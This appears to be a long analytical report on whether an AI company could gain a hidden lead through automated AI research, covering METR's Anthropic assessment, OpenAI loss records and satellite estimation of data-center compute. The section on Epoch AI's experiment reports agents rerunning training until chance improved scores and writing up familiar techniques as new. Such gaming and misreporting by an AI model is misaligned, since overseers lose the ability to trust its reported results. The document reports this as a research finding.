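Whether a takeoff could stay hidden depends partly on what kind of data work remains. Automated researchers could further filter the files a company already has by training small models on different selections and keeping whichever worked best, and nobody outside would see it. But a fixed collection can be improved only so much, and new material has to come from someone. A leader might license archives or pay experts to write down how they solve problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using the accounts of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI to estimate how much companies spend on data, and a rival could watch the same suppliers.

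Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes two possible ways around a data shortage. Companies can build artificial environments in which an AI practices billions of times, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours of training. They can also look for algorithms that learn more from each example, which must be possible because people do it. Either would be software work that the leader could do internally.

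### Practice in the outside world

Artificial environments work well for chess, where the rules determine who has won. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most valuable work is different, and that a takeoff therefore could not stay inside a data center. AI systems become good at what they practice. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, so learning more from each example wouldn't help. Programming is the main exception, because the code is the work.

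Reed thinks simulating the work would not help either, because automated researchers could not tell whether a simulated negotiation was realistic without having seen real ones. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. Some of the information does not exist until people act, because nobody knows what customers will pay for until someone offers it. An AI that improved itself in isolation would keep getting better at its own tests but do badly outside them. Reed expects progress to look "less like a datacenter compounding in private" and more like a slow process of selling, deploying and learning from customers.

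If that is right, a leader could not develop broadly superhuman AI in secret, because it would have to deploy its systems in thousands of businesses, where staff would see what the systems could do.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) agrees that a shortage of data would slow a takeoff but doubts that it would stop one. Its best argument distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both. The Transformer was designed for text and now also handles images and sound. Humans evolved to learn what hunters on the savanna needed to know, but some have learned string theory. So if automated researchers designed an algorithm that learned from very few examples, it would probably also learn quickly in a hospital or a factory.

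Reed anticipates this and asks how the researchers would know which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that they would have access to some real tasks. Checking a general learner should also take far fewer real tasks than teaching a model every job separately. A company could run these checks with a few discreet partners or its existing customers. The need for practice might therefore leave much less visible evidence than Reed expects.

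The loop can also continue without broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and only the narrow ones enter their condition for acceleration. A company could therefore pull far ahead in programming, mathematics and other work with easily checked answers while its AI remained mediocre at running a business. Outsiders who judged the company by its economic effect would miss such a lead, but a rival government would still have reason to care about it, because breaking into computer systems is mostly programming.

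### Whether AI can do the research

All of this assumes that AI can both carry out existing methods and invent new ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI tested this directly. Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

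OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its technique slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with a technique that brought no improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their transcripts show they recognized this would inflate the results. Their write-ups made familiar or useless techniques sound new. A company that used such agents would need people to check everything the agents reported, and the time this took would limit how fast the research could go.

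This was a single task, and both models were out of date when the results appeared. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, and it still fell short of the original, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

The AI company Prime Intellect found much stronger performance on a more sharply defined problem. Its agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, starting from a baseline of 3,290. The human record was 2,600, and Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method, but they were good at finding and tuning combinations of known ones when they could measure success with a single number.

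If that pattern lasts, progress may come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double it. Further progress then depends on the parts of research that AI has not accelerated.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that this limit is less likely than the others to prevent a takeoff. It estimates how quickly AI is taking over research tasks from the length of the tasks that models can complete, which METR found had been doubling about every four months since 2023. In its simulations, automation spreads fast enough for a takeoff in 85% of cases, while efficiency improves fast enough in only 56%. But the calculation assumes that length alone decides whether AI can do a task. Epoch AI's agents had plenty of time and compute,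 but they didn't come up with a good idea and weren't honest about it.

As long as that is true, the scarce resource is people who can tell a real discovery from a lucky result. A leader would have to keep them on the project and might have to hire more, and any of them could resign, join a rival or talk about the work.

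## What measurements inside Anthropic and OpenAI showed in 2026

In late 2026, people outside the leading AI companies had a rare chance to check their beliefs about the pace of research against the companies' own records. Anthropic let METR study its internal data. OpenAI and then Anthropic published figures on how well their models predict text at the end of pretraining. Both companies had sped up on at least one internal measure, though neither was in a pure software takeoff, because both kept adding chips. Comparing these measures with what was publicly known gives some idea of how much outsiders can miss.

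### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use the company's released models for free during the work. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it worked from records and what people told it.

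The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, which allows only for error in each model's score and not for METR's assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

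Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They relied partly on evidence that the public has not seen.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace had doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace each year, and hiring and other causes would be adding 0.2. AI's share was probably smaller at first, because METR thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

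People still directed the research. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. AI mostly removed delays. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them.

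*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone worried about a growing lead, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, along with estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic said it made them to avoid helping other developers. If that was the reason, any leading company would have the same reason to withhold such evidence, because the evidence that best shows how a company got ahead is also the most useful to a rival trying to catch up.

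dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, found a telling example. One Anthropic researcher had given METR a favored explanation for the acceleration, and it was something other than AI. Anthropic had redacted what it was. Readers therefore know that someone inside the company doubted the main conclusion, but they can't judge whether the doubt was reasonable.

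METR's access also depended on Anthropic. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect the access companies give it in the future.

### What outsiders had missed

Outsiders already knew that Anthropic's models had become much better. Claude Mythos Preview, an especially large improvement, was public knowledge. But anyone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

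A one-time jump in capability gives a company a fixed lead, while a lasting acceleration makes the lead grow. Suppose two companies each gain 15 points a year on an index, and one of them releases a model 7 points above its trend. If its pace stays at 15, it remains about half a year ahead. If its pace has doubled to 30, its lead grows by 15 points every year, which is a full year of progress at the old pace.

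METR could check whether the rise was a single jump because Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which put internal and public models on the same timeline. The internal models continued the steep rise, so a single jump no longer fitted the data. Mowshowitz says that they also raised the estimate to about 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in the system card (the technical document published with a model) for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

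Public data therefore already showed most of the speedup. Over a year, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 equals only about two and a half months of progress at the old pace. The internal models were more useful as evidence that the change was lasting, which is what a rival would most want to know.

The points on METR's chart also allow other readings. dprkay had an AI model redraw the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old one. The error bars are so large, dprkay adds, that the whole change could also be noise.

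Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But about six weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had also reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, while warning that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

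Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's findings, because people inside the companies had been saying publicly that research was speeding up. Outsiders had therefore been told part of what they missed, but had not believed it. They had some reason for caution, since a company may say it is pulling ahead to impress investors and customers. AP (2026) reported the acceleration the same day METR confirmed it.

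The risk report that Anthropic published in August shows more directly what the company held back, because METR read both the public and private versions. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but said it had not reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

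The public wording agreed with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly credit the change to AI. Anyone who read only the public version would have thought that Anthropic was still short of this threshold. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. It published that judgment on November 5, 16 weeks later.

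The public version did reveal that Anthropic was using a model internally that nobody outside the company could have tested. Anthropic called it Model 2 and did not intend to release it. In a commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of the released Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic deliberately left out some general skills because it wanted the model only for internal work. If so, an index of general ability would understate the kind of lead that matters most in a software takeoff.

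Earlier disclosures had left more out. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. METR reviewed the report in May 2026 and accepted the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence, but found that the report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. By METR's later dating, such an acceleration had already been under way for about seven months.

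### From doubled progress to ten times the labor

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts from effective compute. Suppose better software and more training compute had each supplied half of the old pace, and the total pace has since doubled. If training compute is still growing as before, software's contribution must have risen from half of the old pace to one and a half times it, so software progress must have tripled. If software had supplied two-thirds of the old pace, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

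Software progress depends on experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that

software progress ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling software progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's human staff was still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution had to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. It differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, whose members would duplicate one another's work.

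In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The agreement with Cotra's figure is not strong support, because people voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to how much labor matters relative to experiments. The table shows how many times as much labor the speed-up would take, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

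| Software progress compared with before | Labor's weight 1/3 | Labor's weight 1/2 (Cotra) | Labor's weight 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 times | 16 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 3 times | 27 | 9 | 7.4 |

If Cotra is roughly right, AI multiplied Anthropic's research labor by ten while its products improved twice as fast. A rival that judged the company's automation by the pace of its products would have badly underestimated it. A company could automate much of its research before the results looked extraordinary from outside.

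But the same arithmetic makes the next doubling hard. Software and chips each supplied half of the old pace, so if growth in chips doesn't speed up, a fourfold pace would need software to improve seven times as fast as it originally did, which takes 49 times the original labor. Cotra says that simply extrapolating the compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. On these assumptions, AI's contribution would have to keep multiplying very quickly for that to happen.

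### The loss records

The measurements at Anthropic mostly concerned finished models. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which includes 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, covers an earlier stage and gives a different picture of the same period. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between at each step. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year.

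The sevenfold increase is so large partly because the old rate was close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's products improved greatly in those years, mostly through training after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes and failures, was an important part of that training. For example, GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

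People who followed OpenAI's products saw rapid progress both while the pretraining loss was almost flat and after it started to fall, so they could not easily tell that the source of the progress had changed. A rival would have wanted to know, because better pretraining gives a company a stronger starting point for all its later training.

Some of the change could be an artifact of measurement, as Ord has pointed out, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for that. This might have distorted the comparison between those two models, but it happened too early to explain a break in 2026.

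Anthropic responded within two weeks. On December 4 its chief science officer published the company's own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarks that AI companies rarely share such data. The commentator Nathan Calvin had suspected that the unredacted version of METR's assessment contained equivalent figures. If he was right, Anthropic withheld such figures in November and published them in December, after a competitor had published its own.

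Outsiders cannot tell who is ahead just by comparing the two curves. Mowshowitz explains that scores depend on the tokenizer, the training data and other things that vary between companies, so the curves are better evidence of each company's own pace than of the gap between them. Kaplan stresses that they also leave out reinforcement learning. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree to limits based partly on loss, and stay below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A company that kept to such a limit could still extend its lead through reinforcement learning, or use the time to look for better training methods.

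The loss record also differs from the capability scores. It bends sharply in 2026, but neither the ECI nor the MCI, an index METR uses, shows a corresponding break. To explain the gap, METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the extra text they write while working on a problem. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual research, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

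The hypothesis would fit the history of OpenAI's models. If the 2024 and 2025 models gained mainly by learning to use longer reasoning well, their scores could rise while the loss hardly moved. Better pretraining could then have kept scores rising at a similar rate in 2026. In that case, outsiders relying on benchmark indices would have missed a real change at OpenAI, even though they could test every public model. But if the measurement problems turn out to be serious, the indices were right and the change was smaller than it seemed.

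### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR judged that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, but it relied heavily on evidence it could not publish. Several other explanations fit at least part of the public record, and most of them involve no feedback loop.

In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have moved to large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. On the ordinary ECI, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's pace showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If coding agents caused the later change, it is odd that each company doubled its pace only once and the industry's leading edge did not speed up a second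 time, to four times its original pace.

On this account, Anthropic's lead would come from software but would not be self-reinforcing. The company would have been catching up on a method its rival already used, and would now be moving faster only because it started at a somewhat higher pace. Outsiders would also have missed less, since nostalgebraist finds the late-2025 break using public scores, without any internal models.

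Combined figures can hide this sort of difference between companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd describes a similar pattern in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose.

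Late reinforcement learning cannot explain OpenAI's loss record, because it happens after pretraining. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the record came from a backlog of discoveries. OpenAI was widely thought to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could have applied all the delayed discoveries together and used chips it already had for larger training runs. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks any other explanation has to account for the record better.

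Working through a backlog of delayed ideas would also be software progress, and it could give a company a sudden lead without any automated research. Outsiders would find it about as hard to detect as a feedback loop, although in this case Brockman's remark gave them a fair description about eight months before they had the numbers. Unlike a feedback loop, a backlog runs out, so pretraining would slow again once OpenAI had used the delayed ideas, unless AI was by then finding new ones fast enough to replace them.

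Larger training runs might also explain part of the change at Anthropic. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If its training used more compute than the company's trend would predict, later models might return to a slower pace. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is evidence against compute as the full explanation. One unusually large model could still explain a jump, with AI or something else causing the faster pace afterwards.

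A lead from larger runs would be a hardware lead, even if the company had put up no new buildings. Rivals might not see the runs, but they could estimate how many chips the company had and work out roughly how large the runs could have been.

The most direct challenge to a software-only reading concerns experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula much like Cotra's:

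software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labor if research compute stays the same, but only three times as much if research compute also triples. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for growth in research compute puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%.

Tadepalli's argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and METR, which saw data on training compute, reached a different conclusion. But the argument is about a company's whole research effort, which takes far more compute than its final training runs. If it is right, it also weakens Davidson's inference that extra labor had sped up research without a matching increase in compute. Anthropic would then have needed more and more chips to keep accelerating, either from new data centers or by diverting chips from serving its customers.

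If a feedback loop explains the faster pace, the pace should keep rising in 2027. If the cause was a late move to reinforcement learning, the pace should hold steady at a higher level, and if it was a backlog or an unusually large run, the pace should fall back. More data would help distinguish these explanations, but the available tests are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, and METR found that the benchmarks Anthropic uses internally were increasingly saturated. When models already solve nearly all the tasks in a test, even a large improvement barely changes the score, so a company that relied on such tests could fail to notice its own acceleration.

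## What satellites, permits and power data reveal about AI data centers

Outsiders learned from OpenAI that its pretraining had sped up, but they can measure a company's data centers without its cooperation. AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling units that remove it are usually on the roof or beside the building, where anyone with a good satellite photograph can count them. Analysts combine these photographs with permits and utility records to estimate how many chips a site can hold. A company would therefore have trouble hiding an attempt to get ahead by building more data centers, although published estimates in megawatts can look more precise than they are.

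### From a photograph to a number of chips

The first clue to a new site is usually a news story, a company announcement or a planning document. In one example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, staff had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site by chance while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

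Analysts next have to identify each structure. Data halls and warehouses are both very large buildings with flat, pale roofs, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide with two case studies, recommends looking at what surrounds the building. If there are only trucks and loading areas, it is probably a warehouse. A data hall has cooling equipment, which looks like rows of boxes with fans on top, and backup generators, which look like regular rows of thinner boxes without fans. It also has a substation, which in the United States is an open gray lot full of transformers and cables. In China and the Gulf states, the substation is often inside its own building. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten meters, are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built.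 To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts have to buy images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

Epoch AI concentrates on the cooling equipment because power is often unknown, and, as its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, "cooling is pretty useful" for estimating it. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

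IT power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The second overhead covers the power used by everything in the server room except the AI chips. Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for recent Nvidia servers.

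One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling overhead for a Google building should lie between 1 and 1.2, so take 1.1, and suppose for the moment that the building is full of Nvidia B200 chips, which use about 1,200 watts each:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
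|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 7 towers × 30.1 MW | 210.5 MW |
| IT power | 210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 | 191 MW |
| Chips | 191 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) | 92,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 92,000 × 2.5 | 230,000 |

In fact, Google mostly uses its own chips. Epoch AI thinks the Omaha site holds a mix of older and newer ones, and its figures for the whole site come to about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, the building would have the computing power of about 160,000 H100s instead of 230,000. Both estimates use the same photograph and differ only in which chips they assume are inside.

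Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If computing power per megawatt is just as uncertain, and both are off by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the errors multiply to a factor of 1.96, and the true figure could be as low as 82,000 or as high as 314,000. If the errors are independent, they often partly cancel, so the 80% range is a factor of about 1.6 either way, or roughly 100,000 to 257,000.

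A permit in Omaha provides a good check on the first step. It lists the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the capacity that the model predicted. However, Epoch AI has found true cooling figures in only two cases, and manufacturers' specifications would allow the model to be wrong by a factor of two. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because the result was absurd, but a smaller mistake of the same kind might have gone into the database.

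### What permits, power records and heat add

Photographs show only what a company has already built, so permits are useful for learning what it plans to build. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel. The application often lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and it may also include blueprints and the number of buildings. Backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup than they would need to keep everything running. Plans also change after a company files them, and many local governments don't put permits online.

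Analysts compare as many sources as they can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building, some from direct reports and some from its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Analysts can also use reports from grid operators. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported large new customers in 2024, many of them data centers.

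The Federation of American Scientists' second case study, of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, shows how these records can be used together. An image from October 2025 shows three substations. The year before, Memphis's utility had labeled two of them on a Google Earth image, one at 8 megawatts and the other, then still planned, at 150. The third is about the same size as the larger one, so the study infers that it also supplies about 150 megawatts. The utility had already announced in May 2025 that xAI would get another 150 megawatts, for a total of 300, so the inference was not a blind test. Epoch AI's estimates from the site's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, a span that includes the utility's total but is much less precise.

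Photographs revealed more than permits did about the gas turbines that xAI had brought in to generate its own power. The permits available in 2024 covered 15 temporary turbines. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35, so the permits left out more than half of them. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

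xAI put turbines for Colossus 2, its next site in Memphis, across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to notes in Epoch AI's database that 404 Media quotes. Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running, based on posts by xAI's founder, Elon Musk, for the number and images of the turbines for evidence that the chips had power.

Ordinary images are less good at showing whether a finished building is in use. Thermal images can help, because a working data center is warm. A video for the Pulitzer Center reports that 25 years of satellite images show a heat island around a data center in Pando, Uruguay. In March 2026 the London company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal imaging satellite with 3.5-meter pixels. SatVu's sales pitch, *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, promises investors that they will see when a site starts up,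 often days or weeks before any announcement, and whether only one building on a supposedly complete campus is drawing power. Its claim to work in any weather is too strong, since thick clouds also block thermal infrared. Heat also doesn't show what the computers are doing. SatVu's own example, in Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, is a hot site in Rockdale, Texas, where they were mining cryptocurrency.

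### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists' other case study is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna Data Centers announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site with 20 data halls. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth. But satellite images contradicted Khazna's claim that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025.

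On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. The foundations were unfinished in an image from April 3, and builders were still working on them in images from May and June. The steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In the same statement, it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better than the original date.

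A government that believed the announcements about Ajman would have expected the chips to be running more than a year too early. Analysts usually worry about the opposite error, that a rival has more computing power than it admits. Satellite images can therefore reveal that a race has started, but they can also calm one by showing that a rival is behind its announced schedule.

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that analysts can still verify the visible infrastructure and make broad estimates of capacity.

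The reply is right about power. Epoch AI can usually estimate a building's capacity closely enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one. Data centers typically use only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, but capacity limits the number of chips. Heim and Pilz's objection still holds for the chips themselves. The Omaha estimate changed by more than 40% depending on the type of chip, which Epoch AI had to infer from data on who buys which chips. Even the Federation of American Scientists advises against using images to find data centers from scratch or to follow what happens in them once they are finished.

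### How much of the world's compute is on the map

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a database of 13 sites in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By late November, it covered 99 sites, and Colossus 2 had overtaken New Carlisle as the largest by power, with 1,246 megawatts. On December 3, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46%.

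Going from 13 sites to 99 only about tripled the share of the world's AI compute that the database covered, because Epoch AI had started with some of the largest sites and the total kept growing. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 46% estimate is also very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. That means 21% to 70% of the world's AI compute was at places the database didn't cover. Most of it was probably missing because Epoch AI hadn't got to it yet or because the buildings were too small to attract attention, not because it was secret.

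Epoch AI acknowledges that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of capacity. Twelve 80-megawatt sites would have nearly as much power as New Carlisle, but each might look like an ordinary business park. Amazon's standard data centers are hard to assess even when analysts know where they are, because they have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. A site that a developer deliberately hid would be even harder to find.

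The database often can't show who uses the chips, either. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, and the contracts are often secret. Colossus 1 now belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. An analyst who credited every site's compute to its owner would count those chips toward one of Anthropic's competitors.

The method does better at following growth. Sites in the original database took between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power, which gave outsiders plenty of time to notice. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and a year later it put the site at 1.475 million. It had also expected five sites to pass a gigawatt of total power by July 2026, but at least one of them, Meta's Prometheus, was probably still short in late November.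 The later figures come from much the same method as the forecasts, so they are weak evidence of its accuracy. But they suggest that an outsider can predict a year ahead roughly how much hardware a leading company will have.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

The method is harder to apply in China because outsiders have fewer of the permits and company disclosures that make up for much of what photographs leave out at American sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, tried it on an Inner Mongolia campus owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips.

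The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye left them out. Using the model, they estimated a combined 286 megawatts of IT power for the remaining four buildings, which have dense cooling on their roofs.

Cottier and Bye then had to find out which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts". A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each. With such clues, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of each building:

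| Date of evidence | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
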